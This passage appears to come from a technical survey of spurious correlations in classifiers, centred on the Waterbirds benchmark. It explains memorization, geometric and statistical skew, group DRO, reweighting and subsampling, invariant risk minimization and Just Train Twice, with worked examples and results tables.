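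Other studies have looked for memorization inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small share of neurons accounts for much of the accuracy on minority training examples. Interfering with those neurons substantially lowered minority accuracy and had little effect on majority accuracy. *FairDropout* (2025) examined a network that classifies hair color in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are the minority group. Switching off a few neurons was enough to change the network's answer on a minority example, while more had to be switched off to change its answer on a majority example.

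These results show that memorization accompanies the failure, but not that it causes it. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) tests causation in a toy setting by removing the features that identify individual examples. With ordinary training, the model still learned the spurious feature first, but it then learned the core feature and classified new minority examples correctly. When the identifying features were present, memorization left no training errors to push the model to learn the core feature.

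### Failure with a perfect core feature

In Sagawa and colleagues' toy model, the core feature is noisy, so the spurious feature adds information about the label. In Waterbirds, however, the species determines the label, even for the three species that are probably mislabeled. So a classifier that recognized every species would gain nothing from the background.

In a variation on the toy model, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) made the core feature so clean that it would mislead a classifier about once in 100 billion examples. It multiplied the spurious feature by 4 and each of 1,200 noise features by 20, but did not scale the core feature. A classifier trained the ordinary way still relied mainly on the spurious feature and memorized the minority examples. Scale matters because a feature that is four times as large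 needs only a quarter of the weight to produce the same score, and training also adjusts that weight faster. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cow and camel story into a similar problem, with animal features 100 times smaller than the background features.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks with none of these difficulties. The core feature is perfectly predictive, its distribution never changes, and the spurious feature has just two values. The simplest such task has only four distinct points, one for each combination of animal and landscape. The *maximum-margin classifier*, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, ignores the landscape in this task however strong the correlation is. Long training leads a linear classifier to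 this solution, so the four-point task must leave out something that makes classifiers use the background.

One missing element is the variety within each group. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate handwritten digits by their shape grow with the number of digits. They suspect that a larger sample contains more rare and difficult examples. A classifier that uses only the core feature must handle the difficult examples in the whole training set. If it lets the background take care of the majority, it needs the core feature only for the few minority examples, which takes much smaller weights. They call this difference *geometric skew*. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for everything. In a simplified version of their theorem, the weight on a spurious feature with values ±1 satisfies

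$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If *r* is 0.04, the weight on the background is at least 0.6. Moving the animal to the other landscape then lowers its score by at least 1.2, enough to reverse the answer for any example with a margin of 1. If *r* is 1, the upper bound is zero, so the classifier ignores the background.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, worked out when the variety within groups makes a classifier use a spurious feature. The most extreme value in a sample from a normal distribution keeps growing as the sample grows. Among 3,498 values, roughly the number of landbirds on land, it lies on average about 3.6 standard deviations from the center, compared with about 2.3 among 56 values. The large groups therefore extend further toward the boundary and tilt it. If the values have a fixed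 limit, as in a uniform distribution, large and small groups eventually extend equally far, and the classifier ignores the spurious feature.

The other missing element is time. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps increase the weight on the background in proportion to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of majority examples. At 95% that is 0.9 of the largest possible push. Later steps could undo it, but they shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues call this *statistical skew*. They proved that after training time *t*, the background's contribution to the score, relative to the core feature's, is at most of the order of

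$$\frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{\ln t}$$

For *p* = 0.95, the numerator is the logarithm of 19, the same ratio that appeared in the evidence from the background. The denominator grows so slowly that increasing the training time from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units only halves the bound.

One experiment separated the two kinds of skew by comparing two datasets. The first had two copies of each training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. The second repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new difficult examples, so the geometry is the same in both datasets. Networks trained on the second dataset were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, with both digits and small photographs. Statistical skew therefore affects real networks as well as linear classifiers.

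Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute reliance on shortcuts to the maximum-margin solution itself. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with a perfect core feature of size 1, a spurious feature of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On test data in which the spurious feature was wrong 90% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes over the training data. Simplicity in Shah and colleagues' sense cannot explain this result, because both features are linear, and an excess of parameters cannot explain it either, because the classifier had fewer weights than examples.

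An example with invented numbers shows why training uses the spurious feature instead of the perfect one. Using the perfect feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The spurious feature is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1, whose square is 0.01, gives every majority example the same score. If there are ten exceptions and 1,000 noise features, raising each exception's score by 2 through its noise values adds about 0.004 to the sum, or 0.04 for all ten. The total is about 0.05, a twentieth of the sum for the perfect feature. The noise weights also slightly change the other examples' scores, and correcting for that raises the total but leaves it well below 1.

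Puli and colleagues conclude that the standard loss is unsuitable for such tasks because it keeps falling as margins grow. A classifier that uses only the perfect feature gives all examples the same margin, while one that relies on the background gives most examples larger margins than the exceptions. They therefore designed losses that penalize margins beyond a chosen size. In the linear task, when there are fewer weights than examples, only the classifier that ignores the background gives every example the same margin.

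### Which explanation applies to Waterbirds

Waterbirds probably involves all of these mechanisms, and the available tests only partly separate them. In principle, the bird alone is enough to classify every image, but a network trained on 1,113 waterbirds cannot recognize all other waterbirds. The network therefore gets imperfect evidence from the bird, and the thresholds of 62 and 5.7 apply to that evidence.

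Experiments with balanced classes fit the threshold calculation poorly. Making the two classes equally common should lower the threshold for waterbirds on land from 62 to 19. Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% for ordinary training after extensive tuning, and equal classes should raise that to about 91% on the assumptions behind the table above. They got 86.1% when they drew the classes equally often during training, and 82.4% when they discarded landbirds until the classes were the same size. These results are not decisive, because discarding images also removes useful training data, and drawing waterbirds more often may change little once a network fits every image. Still, class frequencies may matter less to a real network than to an ideal classifier.

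Memorization in the last layer does not seem to be necessary for the failure. Chaudhuri and colleagues took the 2,048 features of a network trained on Waterbirds, reduced them to the four combinations that held about 99% of the variation, and fitted a linear classifier to those. A linear classifier can memorize almost no individual images with only four features, yet worst-group accuracy was 66%, compared with 63% with all the features. It rose to 89% after they balanced the groups. The distribution of the leading feature also had long tails, as their theory requires. But the earlier layers had trained on the same images, so memorization there could have shaped the four combinations.

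The evidence for the margin explanation is moderate. On Waterbirds, Puli and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 70.8% with the standard loss and between 75.9% and 80.5% with four losses that limit the margin. The gain is too large to dismiss, although they trained each version only twice and a large gap remained. The loss that did best on Waterbirds came from a different theory, in which the first feature learned deprives the others of training signal, so its success doesn't favor the margin explanation over that one.

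Puli and colleagues also suggest that a high learning rate can keep margins small, which might explain why the results of ordinary training vary so much between laboratories. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) makes a related argument about tasks where the core feature is perfectly informative but hard to learn.

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a newer theory, that networks stop using a shortcut when the pressure toward small weights penalizes it too heavily. Only one of the theory's four predictions held on Waterbirds. The paper attributes this to the network encoding the background at every level, from color and texture up to the type of scene, so that the shortcut has no separate set of weights to shrink. It counts the result as consistent with the theory, which predicts no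 improvement in such cases, but this leaves the behavior of networks on Waterbirds unexplained.

Running the duplication experiment on Waterbirds would be more informative than comparing losses again. Researchers could use the bird masks to paste every training bird onto both land and water, then repeat the pictures with the usual pairings 19 times. If networks trained on those pictures relied on the background as much as before, the greater variety of the majority groups could not be the main cause. Longer training would then help distinguish between the remaining explanations. A slow decline in reliance on the background would point to statistical skew, while no change would suggest that the network's evidence from the birds is too weak.

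## Training methods that know the groups

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. If someone has labeled the background of every training image, a training method can give those 56 images more influence. The best-known method of this kind is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. It uses the group labels only during training, so the finished network classifies new images without them.

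### Minimizing the largest group loss

Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for the worst case within a chosen set of possible test distributions. A very broad set includes implausible distributions, and training for those can make a model too pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited the set to mixtures of the known groups, in any proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. If group *g* has $n_g$ training images, group DRO looks for

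$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Each training step uses only a few images, so the method cannot tell exactly which group has the highest loss at that moment. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group instead, and the weights always add up to 1. One step, for a single image, goes as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training image from it.
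2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where ℓ is the loss on the image and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the image, as in ordinary training, but multiply the size of the adjustment by the group's new weight.

Suppose the four weights start at 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the first image is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0. The group's weight becomes 0.25 × $e^{0.2}$ = 0.305. Dividing each weight by the new total, 1.055, gives 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each of the other groups. The adjustment to the network is then 0.289 times its ordinary size. If the next image is a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1, the multiplier is only $e^{0.01}$, and that group's weight rises from 0.237 to 0.239.

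The changes compound. If the losses stayed at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other groups, the weight of waterbirds on land would reach 0.69 after ten draws from each group and 0.94 after twenty. In real training, the loss of the heavily weighted group falls, and another group's loss may become higher.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Because they changed the group weights gradually, they could also prove that the distance from the best solution shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after *T* steps. The proof assumes a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, so it does not cover neural networks. Running times differed from those of ordinary training by less than 5%.

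### Why group DRO needs regularization

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the model predicts hair color, and blond men are the smallest group. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" often appear in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

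The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets. "Strong penalty" means a penalty on the sum of the squared weights with a coefficient of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, instead of the usual 0.0001. "Early stopping" means stopping after one pass through the training data for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
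|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | no gain | no gain |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group. The largest group loss was then about as small as the average loss, and a network that minimized one also minimized the other. When a group's loss is zero, the update rule multiplies its weight by 1 and leaves the network unchanged. Accuracy on new blond men can still be poor if the network has memorized the ones in the training set.

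Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 17 points, far more than sampling error can explain, although Sagawa and colleagues describe this result as no improvement. Perhaps the group weights affected what the network learned before its losses reached zero.

Regularization keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, so the training objective affects which images it misclassifies. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training concentrated the mistakes in the minority, and the network correctly classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst Waterbirds group. With group DRO, it correctly classified 97.5%. The penalty also kept accuracy on new images closer to accuracy on the training images, so the improvement carried over to the test set. With ordinary training, however, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

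Small groups still had a larger drop between training and test accuracy. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that depends on the group's size:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \left\{ \text{loss}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

With *C* = 2, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore continues to favor the small group until its loss is about 0.23 below the large group's. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With *C* = 4, the adjustment was too strong and improved the small groups at the expense of the large ones. On CelebA, adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only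 1.1 points.

The method also tolerates some error in the choice of groups. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. But the lipstick label is closely related to gender, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if nobody has thought of the spurious attribute.

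### Fixed weights instead of changing ones

A simpler way to use group labels is to draw examples from every group equally often throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method, called group reweighting, with group DRO after tuning the regularization of both. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% against 64.8%). The difference on Waterbirds is close to what chance could produce with 642 test birds, but the difference on MultiNLI is not.

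Equal weights need not lead to equal losses, because some groups are harder to classify than others. Other fixed weights might do better. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex, some set of weights makes the group DRO solution also a solution of the reweighted problem. They also gave a counterexample for losses that are not convex. A simplified version has two groups and three possible settings of the network:

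| Setting | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO chooses C. If group 1 has weight *w* and group 2 has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted losses are 1 − *w* for A, *w* for B and 0.6 for C. For any *w*, at least one of A and B has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no weights lead to C. This could not happen with a convex loss, because a setting halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both groups, which is lower than C's. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving group DRO.

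The counterexample proves that the two methods can differ, but is little evidence of how often they do. Idrissi and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a larger search, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. They ran every combination five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Besides reweighting, they tested subsampling, which randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images.

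They also balanced the classes without using group labels. Another method they included, Just Train Twice, trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. A fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Its attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a gender or religion. The table gives average worst-group accuracy over the five runs.

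| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
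| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

On three of the datasets, the methods that use group labels in training performed about equally well. Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI; without it, group subsampling would average 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Group DRO's scores on Waterbirds also varied the most between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues give an objective for group DRO that doesn't adjust for group size, which may partly explain why their Waterbirds score is lower than the 91.4% reported in 2019.

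Ordinary training did much better than in 2019, reaching 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA after the same search. Using group labels in training therefore added at most 3.6 points on Waterbirds.

### When the simple methods fall short

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO did best on MultiNLI because the dataset's shortcut is mild. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a model must learn other features to classify the rest. Balancing removes the correlation completely but discards most of the data. Group DRO can instead increase a group's weight by only as much as that group's loss requires.

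The amount of discarded data cannot be the whole explanation. Balancing the groups leaves 4.4% of the examples in MultiNLI, 4.7% in Waterbirds and 3.4% in CelebA, yet subsampling works well on the two image datasets. Perhaps a network pretrained on ImageNet needs few examples to tell the two kinds of birds apart, while judging whether one sentence contradicts another takes many more. Idrissi and colleagues take the success of subsampling as a sign that either the benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods use the full data poorly.

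Discarding data shortens each pass through the training set, which took a median of 5 minutes with group subsampling and 39 with group DRO. Subsampling also depends much less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling, 12 for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO.

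One possible explanation for this difference comes from linear classifiers. When the training data are separable, the maximum-margin boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. Giving those examples larger or smaller positive weights doesn't move the boundary, but removing them does. Subsampling can therefore undo the tilt that Chaudhuri and colleagues traced to the extreme examples in large groups. In their experiments on features from trained networks, subsampling raised a linear classifier's worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA.

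Reweighting with early stopping has a similar effect. Training of the best group-reweighted network on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. If each pass consists of 4,795 draws, the network had by then trained on each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times, but had not trained on roughly a third of the images of landbirds on land.

### Group labels for choosing the settings

All the scores in the table depend on group labels in the validation set, including those of methods that use none in training. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much these labels matter by choosing the settings again, this time by average validation accuracy. They report the effect averaged over the four datasets, in percentage points:

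| Method | Worst-group accuracy with validation group labels | Loss without them | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 15.6 | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 19.7 | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 13.1 | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 17.2 | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 10.4 | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 14.9 | 65.6% |

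Ordinary training with group labels for validation scored 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for group DRO with group labels for training only. The labels were therefore more useful for choosing settings than for training.

Someone who has labeled the whole training set can set part of it aside for validation, so the mistake in the last row is easy to avoid. The comparison matters more to someone who can label only a few hundred images and has to decide where to use those labels. A random sample of 300 images from the skewed Waterbirds data would contain only three or four waterbirds on land, too few to choose between models.

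### Environments instead of groups

Group labels require someone to identify the spurious attribute and annotate it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, requires only training data from several sources, called environments, such as different countries, cameras or years. In one country, 80% of the cow photographs might show green pasture, and in another 90%. Pooling and shuffling the photographs discards the evidence that the link between cows and grass varies.

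IRM treats a classifier as two parts. The first, Φ, turns an image into features, and the second, *w*, turns the features into an answer. The method looks for features that allow the same *w* to be the best possible classifier in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

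Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment *e*. The problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains an optimization problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore trained their networks with an approximation called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

In this version, Φ is the whole network, *w* is a number fixed at 1 that multiplies its output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if no small change in the network's overall confidence would reduce the loss in any environment.

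The colored digits illustrate how the penalty works. Color matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, while shape matches it in 75% of both. A network that uses only color and always gives its answer a probability of 85%, the best value for the pooled data, is overconfident in the first set and underconfident in the second. Its penalty, the sum of its squared gradients, is 0.015. A network that uses only shape and gives its answer a probability of 75% has the right confidence in both sets, so its penalty is zero. The color network has the lower loss, 0.85 against 1.12 summed over the two sets, but once λ exceeds about 19, its penalty outweighs this advantage.

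In the experiment, IRMv1 reached 66.9% accuracy on the test set, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. But the comparison gave IRMv1 an advantage. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues used test results to choose the settings for IRMv1 but picked those for ordinary training arbitrarily.

The environments must differ in the strength of the spurious correlation, while the link between the core feature and the label stays the same. Two random halves of one dataset don't differ enough. The four groups of Waterbirds don't work as environments either, because each contains only one class, so the best classifier for a single group always gives the same answer. Splitting by background also fails, because the best guess for a bird that is hard to identify depends on whether the background is land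 or water.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that IRM can extrapolate, while robust optimization over the same environments only interpolates. Group DRO with the two sets of digits as its groups would prepare the network for mixtures in which color predicts the label correctly 80% to 90% of the time, but not for a test set in which color is correct 10% of the time. This limitation disappears when the groups combine class and attribute, because some mixtures of those groups reverse the usual pairing. IRM's potential advantage is therefore greatest when nobody has labeled the attribute.

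### How IRM can fail

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, IRM finds features that remain valid in new environments if it has enough varied training environments. The number the proof requires can grow with the number of input variables, although two or three environments were enough in their experiments. They did not prove this for nonlinear models.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) derived exactly how many environments IRM needs in a simplified model of classification. The label determines the averages of two sets of normally distributed features. One set has the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the relationship varies for the other set, which has $d_e$ features. In the linear case with unlimited data, IRM recovers the ideal classifier if there are more than $d_e$ environments. Otherwise,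 its best solution generally uses the varying features too.

For example, suppose the varying features are the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the light, each with a variance of 1. For cows their averages are 2 and 1 in one country and 1 and 2 in another, and for camels the signs are reversed. The sum of the two features averages 3 for cows in both countries, so IRM would not discard it. In a third country with averages of 3 and 1 for cows, the sum would average 4, and no other combination of the two features would be stable in all three countries. A photograph has many more than two background features, and few datasets come from that many distinct sources.

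The nonlinear result is less encouraging. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that uses only the core features on almost all training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier on all other inputs. When there are many varying features, those other inputs are so rare in training that the penalty is nearly zero. But in a sufficiently different environment, they make up almost all the data. If the correlation with the background is reversed there, the classifier can be wrong nearly all the time.

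This proves that a bad solution can almost satisfy the penalty, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so a model can memorize them.

Their own criticism concerns the gap between IRM and its approximation. They reduced the colored digits to two bits, one for shape and one for color. Shape agreed with the label 90% of the time everywhere. Color agreed with it 80% and 75% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. They then calculated the squared-error loss of the ideal solution for each method:

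| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

A network trained with exact IRM ignores color, but one trained with the approximation relies on color more than an ordinarily trained network does. The second network is too confident when shape and color agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel out in the penalty, which depends only on the network's overall confidence. Adding training environments doesn't help if color is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

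The practical harm in this example is limited because all three solutions are equally accurate. They give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits with these proportions, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, although the calculation predicted that IRMv1 would do worse.

They found that choosing a model was a more serious difficulty. With the original colors, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training over a range of random settings. But the network that best met the IRMv1 objective on the training environments had a higher test loss than one that always outputs zero. There was no known principled way to set λ. Like group DRO, IRMv1 can require labeled data from the rare or unseen case to select a good model.

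### Replies and later work

Some theory supports the original idea. Kamath and colleagues proved that when the set of possible inputs is finite and environments vary smoothly in a precise sense, two environments are almost always enough for exact IRM to identify every invariant predictor. As *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) notes, Toyota and Fukumizu showed in 2023 that, under suitable assumptions, solutions to the IRM objective are robust across environments. These results support the exact objective more than the approximation researchers use in practice.

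Another method is meant for tasks such as Waterbirds, where the core feature determines the label. A network that fits all its training images with large margins has almost no gradient, so its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero even if it relied on the background and memorized the exceptions. Group DRO fails with standard settings for the same reason. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), Ahuja and colleagues addressed this kind of failure in 2021 by adding an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the features can carry. A 2024 study found that this version's calibration was consistent across data sources, meaning its confidence was similarly reliable in each.

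IRM has been less successful in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed it, later found that well-tuned ordinary training performed as well as the best methods for generalizing to new sources. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a 2021 case study on sentence pairs in which IRM improved little on ordinary training. In that account, IRM's advantage depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

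Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to repair IRMv1 or compares other methods against it. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits to the few environments available. It proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond those environments to imitate a more varied set. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) develops another variant and describes ZIN, a 2022 method that uses additional information about each example to infer the environments. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) says that IRM generalizes poorly in theory and practice, but includes it in experiments alongside group DRO because it is so popular.

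The principle still attracts interest outside image classification. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) presents IRM as a machine-learning form of the philosophical view that science seeks what stays the same under transformation. Its example is a linear regression, the setting where IRM has the strongest theoretical support. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text and varies the strength of the shortcuts between training sets. Researchers who can do this already know what the shortcut is, so they could usually label the groups and use reweighting or group DRO instead.

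Group labels in training have become less important for Waterbirds. Jo and colleagues list methods that use group labels only in the validation set, and the best of these scores half a point below group DRO's result from 2019.

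## Training methods without group labels

Group DRO and group balancing require group labels, which are unavailable when the backgrounds have not been labeled or no one suspects that they matter. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the minority images from the behavior of a trained network. Most of these methods first train a network in the ordinary way, and it learns to rely on the easy feature, which on Waterbirds is the background. This network tends to misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds, so its mistakes can substitute for the missing group labels. The methods then train a second network with extra weight on the images the first one misclassified.

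### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice*, published in 2021, uses a simple version of the recipe:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for *T* passes through the training data.
2. Collect the training images that this network misclassifies. They form the error set *E*.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of every image in *E* and one copy of every other image.
4. Train a second network on the new set in the ordinary way and discard the first.

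The second network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+ \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

The two main settings are *T* and λ. With λ = 1, the method is ordinary training. If *T* is too large, the first network memorizes the exceptions and the error set is almost empty. If *T* is too small, the network makes many mistakes unrelated to the background. The researchers tried values of *T* from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy was high only between about 40 and 60. They chose *T*, λ, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

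| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

The researchers then used the group labels to examine the error set. It contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these 49 made up only 19.1% of the set, so it had about 257 images in total. The other counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published ratios. The last column shows the new training set for λ = 50, chosen here for illustration.

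| Group | Training images | In the error set | In the new set if λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 2,457 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 3,516 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 7,721 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,694 |

More than half of the error set came from a majority group, waterbirds on water. The researchers suggest that the first network misclassified these birds because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Leaving them out of the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. The counts in the last column may explain why. In the new set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds in front of forests by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 62 to 1 originally, and waterbirds outnumber landbirds on water by 2.2 to 1. Without the extra copies of waterbirds on water, the set would have 1,057 waterbirds and 3,516 landbirds on water, and a water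 background would become evidence for "landbird".

In another test, the researchers replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, and chance could easily explain the difference from the result with the original error set. So the method seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and it seems to matter little which images the first network misclassified.

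Later comparisons disagree about how much Just Train Twice improves on ordinary training. Two of them appear in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024). The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

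| Comparison | ERM | Just Train Twice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Train Twice* | 72.6% | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | 0.1 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 83.1% | 3.0 |
| Han and Zou | 62.6% | 83.8% | 21.2 |

The scores for Just Train Twice span less than four points, while those for ordinary training span 23. The reported gain therefore depends mostly on how well the researchers tuned ordinary training.

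### Changing one step of the recipe

*Learning from Failure* (2020) trains both networks at the same time. The first uses a loss that emphasizes examples it already classifies easily, which strengthens its bias. The second weights each image by the first network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses. An image with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, while one with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets 0.09. This method reached 78.0% on Waterbirds in the comparison in *Just Train Twice*.

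An older method, which minimizes the conditional value at risk, has no first network. At every step it trains on the fraction of images with the highest current loss. It reached 75.9%. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the images it selected, and the selection kept changing during training. Just Train Twice also did worse when the researchers updated its error set often. It reached 77.1% with updates every 10 passes and 88.6% with updates every 50. The minority images probably leave the set once the network has fitted them, so they lose their extra weight before the network has learned a general rule.

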